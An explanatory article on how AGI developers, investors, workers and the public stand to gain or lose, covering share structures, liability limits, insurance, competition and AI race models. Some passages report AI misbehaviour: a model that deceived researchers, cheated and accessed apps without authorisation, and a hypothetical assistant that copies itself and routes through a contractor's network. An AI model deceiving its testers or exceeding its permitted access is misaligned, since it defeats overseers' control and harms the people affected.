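# Incentives of AI developers, investors and the public if a company builds AGI

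## What developers, investors and the public each stand to gain and lose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A handful of companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They raise money from investors, pay staff partly in shares and choose their directors under much the same rules as other companies. If one of them succeeded, its owners could become enormously rich, because the company would own something able to do most of the work people are now paid to do. Everyone else might also gain a great deal, from cheap expertise to new medicines, but they might lose their livelihoods or suffer worse harm. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own filing for investors, as Lichtenberg notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure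 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

People disagree about whether ordinary company rules are enough to govern a company that builds AGI. Much of the disagreement is about how the people who would collect the profits, the people who would suffer the harm and the people who make the decisions are often not the same. Developers are the companies that build the most capable models, together with the founders, managers and employees who run them. The public is everyone affected by such a company who neither owns it nor works for it, including people in other countries.

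### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not require consciousness or human-like thinking. Other developers define AGI differently. As the Chinese technology writer 吴 explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk, while Google DeepMind sorts systems into five levels by how well and how generally they perform.

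A loose definition of AGI does more damage in a contract than in a mission statement, because billions of dollars can depend on it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its largest investors, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to decide whether it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording. According to documents that the news site The Information described in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system better than any doctor or engineer would have failed that test if it could not earn the money, while a much less capable one with a huge market might have passed. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

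People also announce AGI without any test. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sells the chips. The scores that 吴 collects include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office work. If AGI is about paid work, the AutomationBench score matters more, and it is evidence against the September claims.

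Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a vague promise with no near date can keep drawing investment because nobody can check it. He also doubts that AGI is technically feasible. That doubt has become less credible since, but the argument about investment does not depend on it.

### Rights to the money and rights to decide

An ordinary share gives its holder two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits or sale value. Control rights let the holder choose directors or approve or block decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Shares usually include both kinds of rights, but a company can separate them.

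Suppose Ana starts a company and sells most of it to Ben. Ben gets 98% of the profits. Ana gets the other 2% and keeps a special share that carries no profits but a majority of the votes, so she picks the directors. In a year when the company makes $10 million, Ben receives $9.8 million and Ana $200,000. Now suppose a project would double the profits but foul the well of the village next door, whose residents have no votes and no claim on the profits. Turning it down would cost Ben $9.8 million a year and Ana only $200,000, so Ana can more easily refuse it on moral grounds. She can just as easily waste Ben's money on a vanity project, which is why large investors dislike the arrangement.

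Economists call the damage to the well an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If Ana's researchers discovered how to purify water and other villages copied the method for free, the benefit to those villages would also be an externality.

Anthropic has split its shares in much this way. According to Lichtenberg's account of the filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. "Class N" shares, which go mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, have the same claim on profits as the shares offered to the public but no vote except where required by law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*.

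This also happens outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The share structure may have little to do with this, since founders who can insist on keeping voting control tend to be those whose shares are in high demand.

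### The parties

Founders often hold a much larger share of the votes than of the profits, though even a small share of such a company is worth a fortune. Each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the November 2026 offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth, which would leave about $4 billion and would not affect the votes attached to the special share. Employees with shares have a smaller stake in the company's value, and usually little formal power beyond the ability to object or leave.

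Venture investors fund companies that are not yet profitable, hoping that a few will grow enormously. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that in June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing more money than they made. The return on a stake in either company therefore lies mostly in the future. Company law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they paid for their shares, however much harm the company does.

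Suppliers are harder to classify because they both invest in developers and receive money from them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the prospectus, reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so much of what shareholders invest will go to suppliers, some of whom are also shareholders. These suppliers' stock carries no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't prove that suppliers use them.

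Some suppliers have backed more than one developer. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and has a $50 billion investment deal with OpenAI, while Microsoft has stakes in both, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. Amazon's deal obliges it to buy all its remaining OpenAI shares within five business days of a milestone that is redacted in the public filing. A supplier with money in several developers has more reason to care whether they all keep building than which of them wins.

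Members of the public can become part-owners of a developer once it lists its shares. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for small investors, as Revell reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). But the 1.127 billion shares offered (Anthropic, 2026) were only about 7% of the company, judging by the share counts in the filing. Small investors could therefore have bought between 1 and 2% of Anthropic in the offering, which would give them almost no influence over it. Customers don't get a vote either. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that largely the same people make decisions about Claude whether someone buys shares or pays for a subscription. Users can still switch to another developer. Businesses have the most influence when they do, since they provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to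 remarks by Brockman that Kitson reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

Workers could lose wages, since OpenAI's definition of AGI describes a machine that does their jobs better than they do. Part of what they lost would reach employers and customers as lower costs, so economists do not usually treat a wage cut from new competition as a market failure, though it is still a loss to the worker. Taxpayers would be affected next, because governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed support. People abroad face the same risks but cannot vote in the United States, where the main developers have their headquarters. A few foreigners are owners. Investors from the United Arab Emirates helped lead OpenAI's autumn fundraising, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

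In the table, "badly" covers both a developer failing as a business and an AI doing serious harm. A bankruptcy would hurt investors and staff far more than the public, but a large enough disaster would hurt everybody, so founders and investors also have a self-interested reason to want safe systems.

| Party | Gains if AGI goes well | Loses if it goes badly | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Great wealth and influence | Most of their fortune and their reputation | Strategy and what to release, often with a majority of votes |
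| Employees with shares | Shares worth many times a salary | Their jobs and the value of unsold shares | How they do their own work, and whether to stay |
| Venture investors | A large multiple of their stake | The stake | Whether to fund the next round and on what terms; sometimes a board seat |
| Cloud and chip suppliers who invest | Sales as well as rising shares | Unpaid bills, idle equipment and the stake | When to release capacity and financing, within their contracts |
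| Buyers of listed shares | A higher share price, perhaps dividends | What they paid | When to sell; their votes may change nothing |
| Users | Better and cheaper services | Harm from faulty systems, or dependence on one provider | Which product to use |
| Workers | Cheaper goods, and higher pay where AI makes them more productive | Wages and bargaining power | How to vote, and whether to organise or strike |
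| Taxpayers | More revenue and better public services | Shrinking revenue and the cost of support or rescue | Which government writes the rules |
| People abroad | New medicines and cheap services | Much the same as people at home, with less claim on the tax revenue | Only what their own governments can enforce |

### Who owns the main developers in December 2026

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19; its founders control the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a public purpose and the interests of others). The Foundation held only 26% of the shares in October 2025, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other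 investors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and fundraising since then will have shifted those figures. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027; EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* narrows that to the first half of the year, without naming a source, and adds that weak demand led OpenAI to cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, so investing in it also means buying into search and advertising. Through Google, Alphabet also owns about 13% of Anthropic. Elon Musk's AI business is part of the rocket company SpaceX, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News'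 *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

### An obedient AI still has owners

Researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, which is separate from the question of whom the makers serve. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists two separate aims: keeping systems "aligned with human intent" and preventing power from concentrating in a few companies, governments or individuals. A developer could achieve either aim without the other. For example, an AI owned by a charity would still be dangerous if it ignored its instructions.

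Suppose a company builds an AGI that carries out every order of its board perfectly. The board could ask it to design a cheap vaccine, or to work out what price would extract the most money from patients who have no alternative. The AGI would do either task equally well, so the public would still depend on whether the directors cared about its interests.

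## The argument that profit and the public interest come apart at AGI

Nobody at a company has to be wicked for its decisions to hurt the public. Its owners may simply stand to gain from a risk that is far too large for everyone else. The argument that AGI would put a developer's owners in that position has four steps:

1. Owners keep the gains from a risky decision, while limited liability stops their losses at the value of their shares.
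2. With AGI, the possible harm is greater than any company could pay for.
3. The things that usually keep companies in line (competition, lawsuits, regulation, and the bargaining power of workers and voters) get weaker.
4. So the choice that is best for the owners can be bad for everyone taken together.

Parts of this argument already apply without AGI. Premise 1 is roughly true of every limited company, and a nuclear reactor can also do more damage than its owner could pay for. AGI would make the possible damage larger and, if premise 3 is right, leave fewer constraints on its owners.

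### An invented example

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has built an AGI, and its board must decide whether to release it now or keep testing. All the figures are invented. An early release has a 99% chance of going well, which would make the owners $0.5 trillion richer and give users $0.4 trillion of benefit beyond what they pay. It has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that ruins the company and does $100 trillion of harm to other people, close to the world's annual output.

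The bottom row of the table is the sum of each result multiplied by its probability. Amounts are in trillions of dollars, relative to not releasing early.

| Outcome | Chance | Owners | Users | Other people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes well | 99% | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Disaster | 1% | −1.5 | 0 | −100 | −101.5 |
| Expected result | | +0.48 | +0.396 | −1 | −0.124 |

If the company releases the AGI, its owners can expect to gain about $480 billion, but everyone together, owners included, can expect to lose about $124 billion. A board that cared only about share value would still release it.

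With the same stakes, the conflict exists whenever the chance of disaster is between about 0.9% and 25%. In that range, an early release is an expected gain for the owners but an expected loss for everyone together. The owners also have too little reason to make the product safer. Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $512 billion to everyone together but only $10 billion to the owners, so they would turn down a $50 billion safety programme that achieved it.

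### Making the company pay

The usual legal remedy is to make whoever causes harm pay for it. If a court could collect the full $100 trillion, the owners in the example would expect to lose $520 billion by releasing early, so they would wait. But the company has only $1.5 trillion, and its shareholders do not owe the rest.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when it shouldn't, and might then spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

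Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of doing harm *h*. The best amount for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A company with assets *y* will instead minimise *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, since it cannot pay more than it owns. If *y* is smaller than *h*, the company spends too little, and the shortfall grows as *y* shrinks. In the invented example, *y* is 1.5% of *h*.

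The problem is milder where a company is liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But if the company's assets are small enough compared with the harm, it is still cheaper to be careless and risk bankruptcy.

Premise 2 is true only of the worst outcomes. A developer worth a trillion dollars could pay damages for many botched diagnoses, and more easily than a start-up could. The premise still matters because the worst outcomes may account for most of the expected harm, as they do in the example.

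#### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require companies to insure against the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they bear much more of the expected cost of the harm. They also have more reason to be careful, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 if they were uninsured.

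Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium, and both have less to lose than they would without insurance. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with compulsory full cover take no care at all if the insurer cannot observe them. In his examples, an insurer can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators. Judging whether a developer has trained and tested a model properly seems more like assessing operator training than checking for a device.

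The sums are also too big to insure. A fair premium for the invented disaster would be $1 trillion, which would rightly stop the release. But no insurer could pay a $100 trillion claim, so the insurer would be judgment proof too. An insurer with $200 billion of assets could profitably sell the policy for a little over $2 billion, because it could lose at most $200 billion.

Requiring developers to hold enough assets to cover the damage also fails, because nobody has $100 trillion. A lower requirement would help a little, but Shavell points out that it would also shut out people whose activity would do more good than harm.

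#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a case involving a drug company, in which an AI's misalignment becomes apparent while the harm is still limited. A more capable system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that happened, not the larger risk the developer took.

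Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 billion. It also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a related accident that a court can deal with. If courts add $100 billion to the damages for that kind of accident, the developer expects to pay $10 billion, which equals the expected harm, even though nobody could collect after the disaster. But if the chance of disaster is 1%, as in the original example, the same calculation gives punitive damages of $10 trillion, which the company doesn't have either.

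In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil acknowledges that liability also has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a warning first, and that it cannot make a leading developer pay for the harm done when its progress pushes rivals to be less careful. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes making punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks are correlated, which a court would find very hard to estimate.

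Existing US law doesn't go nearly this far. It requires victims to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* says Weil's plan would hold developers liable even if they weren't negligent, and would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

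Other scholars think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem directly. He is right that it would make developers bear more of the risk they create. But liability works worst for a catastrophe with no warning, which is the most worrying case, so somebody would also need the power to block a release.

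### Do the usual restraints get weaker?

At a small scale, the usual restraints often work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that an Ohio electricity company told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The state's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Governments can also tax such harms. Premise 3 is that these methods would work less well against a company with AGI, which is more convincing for some methods than for others.

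#### Competition

Training a leading model is expensive, but using it to answer another question is cheap, so a company's average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than two. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could leave one company, or a small group, dominant across most of the economy.

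Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but training one that is as good six months later costs much less. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib also think that having more users no longer gives a developer much advantage. Models now improve largely by practising in virtual environments that engineers build, so user data matters less.

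The claim that AI companies compete fiercely is persuasive for the market so far. Korinek and Vipra (2025) also describe fierce competition in *Concentrating intelligence*, though they think economies of scale may still lead to concentration. It is unclear whether rivals could keep up with a company whose AGI did its research. A six-month lead might then be worth much more than it is now, particularly if the company kept its best system for its own use so that rivals couldn't copy it.

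If Goldstein and Salib are right, their argument weakens premise 1 as well as premise 3, because competition would pass most of the gains on to customers. In one future they sketch, AI companies have huge revenues and very thin profit margins, yet are still "immensely powerful". But competition could worsen the problem in premise 2, because a company with thin margins has less money to spend on safety and on compensating the victims of accidents.

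Competition also rewards safety only if customers can recognise it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which having AI do a task keeps getting cheaper, while checking the result still takes human time. As a result, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Businesses that use unchecked AI then keep the savings and pass some of the risk on to everyone else. The proposed remedies include better checking tools and making businesses liable for rare but severe harm.

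#### Lawsuits and regulation

Someone harmed by an AI has to know whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

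The law could fix much of this difficulty. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI would run and identifiable people would own, with a digital certificate attached to everything it did. A disaster on the scale of the invented example would probably be easier to trace than a small fault such as a wifi outage, and collecting damages would be harder than proving who was responsible.

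Regulators may struggle to keep up. Faivre and Cen note that governments find it hard to compete with companies for AI specialists, and that many tools for testing and auditing AI are still immature. A developer that becomes enormously rich can also spend more on lobbying. Regulation would become harder as AI improved, but a determined government could still shut a company down, because its data centres need land and electricity and the police could arrest its managers.

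#### Workers and voters

A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AGI does most jobs better than people can, the power workers get from being needed shrinks almost by definition.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same argument to governments. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, like one funded by oil, gets no financial return from educating children. Some parents will still want human teachers, but that won't help if nobody has a reason to fund the schools.

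The evidence from oil states, including the evidence Drago and Laine cite, is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. All three governments could have lived on oil and neglected their people, but only Equatorial Guinea's did, so the source of the money cannot explain the difference.

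Politics explains more. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies depend on what threatens their hold on power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. People could therefore keep much of their influence after losing their economic value, as long as governments still had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine worry that governments would lose that reason, because AI and robots could also replace soldiers and officials. Replacing them would be far more dangerous than the loss of office jobs, but it is also further away, and until it happens premise 3 is only partly true of voters.

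*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It argues that people influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or deciding what to buy, and partly because both depend on them. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced the workers, they would lose their wages and much of this spending would stop unless governments redistributed a great deal of money.

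In this account, people lose power through competition between companies, without any AI having to rebel. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose business to companies that don't, and the winners use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable but lose any say over the economy's direction, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford the basics.

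Drago and Laine mostly describe owners who get rich while the public loses out. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the owners may eventually lose control as well, so even a selfish owner would want to prevent that. But each company would still gain by automating faster than the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, since a society with collapsing demand or serious unrest might stop paying for better AI, though such an interruption would also be bad for the public.

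### Would the owners really want to take the risk?

The invented example assumes that the owners keep more than half of the benefit when things go well. Innovators have usually kept far less. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the value they created. Their share started at around 7% and then shrank.

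If $0.5 trillion were only 2.2% of the benefit, the total would be nearly $23 trillion. Everyone together could then expect to gain about $21 trillion from the early release, even with the 1% chance of disaster. The public might have more reason to complain that the company was too cautious. If the company had to pay for all the harm but kept only a small share of the benefit, it would refuse releases that were good for people overall.

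Nordhaus's estimate seriously weakens premise 1, and it can overturn the conclusion when the risk is small. High share prices are weak evidence against it. Nordhaus calculated that internet-era companies would have had to keep about 90% of the value they created to justify the $6 trillion rise in their shares between 1995 and 2000. AGI might be different because its owner could rent out its labour instead of selling a product that rivals can take apart and copy, but Goldstein and Salib's evidence suggests that rivals would catch up anyway.

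The conclusion is stronger when the choice is between releasing now and releasing later. Nordhaus measured the whole value of innovations, but if a company spent another six months on testing, the public would lose only six months of that value. The company might lose its customers to a rival, which would be a large loss for its owners but a much smaller one for anyone else.

Many investors own shares in nearly every large company, which reduces this conflict but does not remove it. A pension fund of this kind would lose money across the stock market if one developer caused a disaster. In the invented example, however, a fund with an equal slice of every listed company would still profit on average from the early release unless more than $48 trillion of the $100 trillion of harm fell on the companies it owned. Its accounts would not include deaths or damage to things that no company owns.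 If companies replaced their staff with AI and kept the wages as profit, the fund would gain. Founders may also be able to outvote such funds, as they can at Anthropic.

That makes the founders' own potential losses more important. A founder with $20 billion of shares in the hypothetical company, about what each Anthropic co-founder has, would make roughly $6.7 billion from a successful early release. The gain would hardly change how they live, but releasing early would also carry a 1% chance of losing everything, perhaps including their life and their family. Most people in that position would wait, whatever the average shareholder wanted.

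Premise 1 is weakest for catastrophes that would also harm the founders. It is much stronger for harms that rich people could escape, such as mass unemployment or a disaster on another continent. Self-interest also protects the public only if founders judge the danger correctly. A founder who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% when it is really 1% may release the system with a clear conscience. Even a founder who correctly estimates the risk may do the same if they expect a less careful rival to release something similar next month.

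## Competition between companies: when being first pays more than being careful

Suppose two companies have each nearly built AGI, and both would like another six months of testing. If only one waits, its rival releases first and wins the customers, and the public still gets an AGI without the extra testing. Each company may rush even though both would prefer that neither did. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind.

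### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a game. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

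A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In a race between two teams, North and South, neither knows how skilled it or its rival is. Each team's AI works with probability *s*, its level of safety. A working AI is worth 1 to North if North owns it and 1 − *e* if South does, so beating South is worth *se* to North. If North cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, which gains it *dse*/µ. But North wins half the time, and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster by *d*, so it also loses *d*/2. If µ is at least 2*e*, both teams keep full safety. Otherwise they cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(2*e*).

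If µ is 1, giving up all safety helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If *e* is also 1, both teams keep half of the possible safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, as it would if both had kept full safety, so neither gains by taking the risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, still with µ = 1, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

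| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

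When every team knows the others' skill, the leading team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose North is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 1. North keeps 20% safety, because if it kept more, South could overtake it and still have some chance of success. If two teams learn that their skills are nearly equal, they keep almost no safety.

A company's *e* depends on whose interests the company serves. A shareholder whose entire wealth is in one developer loses about the same amount if a rival takes the whole market or if a disaster bankrupts the company, so *e* is close to 1. It is much lower for a founder who would die in the disaster, and close to 0 for a fund with equal stakes in both companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the same model a promise to share the winnings, which could also lower *e*.

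Coming second has probably hurt AI developers less so far than the model assumes, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both worth more than $1 trillion. It would hurt much more if the first company with AGI could use it to get far ahead of everyone else.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they reach the more advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. The companies would be better off under the rule, even without counting any benefit to the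 public.

In this model, companies race partly because each bears only some of the danger it adds, and also because the first to arrive wins a prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the causes, since the order changes the prize's share. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would only reduce the risk from 75% to 54%, because the companies would still be racing.

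These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets how strongly the prize motivates companies so that they spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't prove that the prize causes the racing, but it does show how strong that motive would have to be. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A company with no prize to win would accept that delay for a reduction of as little as 0.75 points.

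Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that companies race harder when they know how far their rivals have got, because sharing the discoveries themselves removes the lead they are racing for. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

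People behave somewhat as these models predict. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. Company decisions differ greatly from choices in a game, but the result suggests that companies that are behind may be the most worrying.

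### Can a careful company make its rivals more careful?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a "race to the top". If a leading company is visibly careful, its rivals' customers, staff and regulators may start to expect the same care from those companies. The leader then raises standards across the industry while continuing to compete.

The racing model gives this idea some support. In the example of North and South, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, if North publicly binds itself to full safety, South can win without cutting as many corners. South's best safety level then rises from 50% to about 82%, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. North wins only a third of the time, but its AI always works when it wins, so its chance of ending up with a working AI rises from 25% to 33%.

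But once South had relaxed, North could raise that chance to 43% by secretly dropping its own safety to 70%. South would have good reason to doubt North's promise unless it could check that North was keeping it.

Published safety policies are some evidence that standards spread. Anthropic issued one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting development and timetables for testing. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they spread. Companies can also weaken their policies under pressure from rivals. In 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if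 rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*.

#### Customers who pay for reliability

A company might also be careful because customers want a product that works. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive researchers during testing.

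OpenAI had a better model nearly ready and chose not to sell it, which is evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution. But customers would have punished the company for this model's faults, because a business that gives an AI access to its accounts will quickly notice if it does things nobody asked for. They would have much less reason to punish a company whose model served them well and helped someone else build a weapon.

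OpenAI may also have lost fewer customers by delaying than it would have at another time. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

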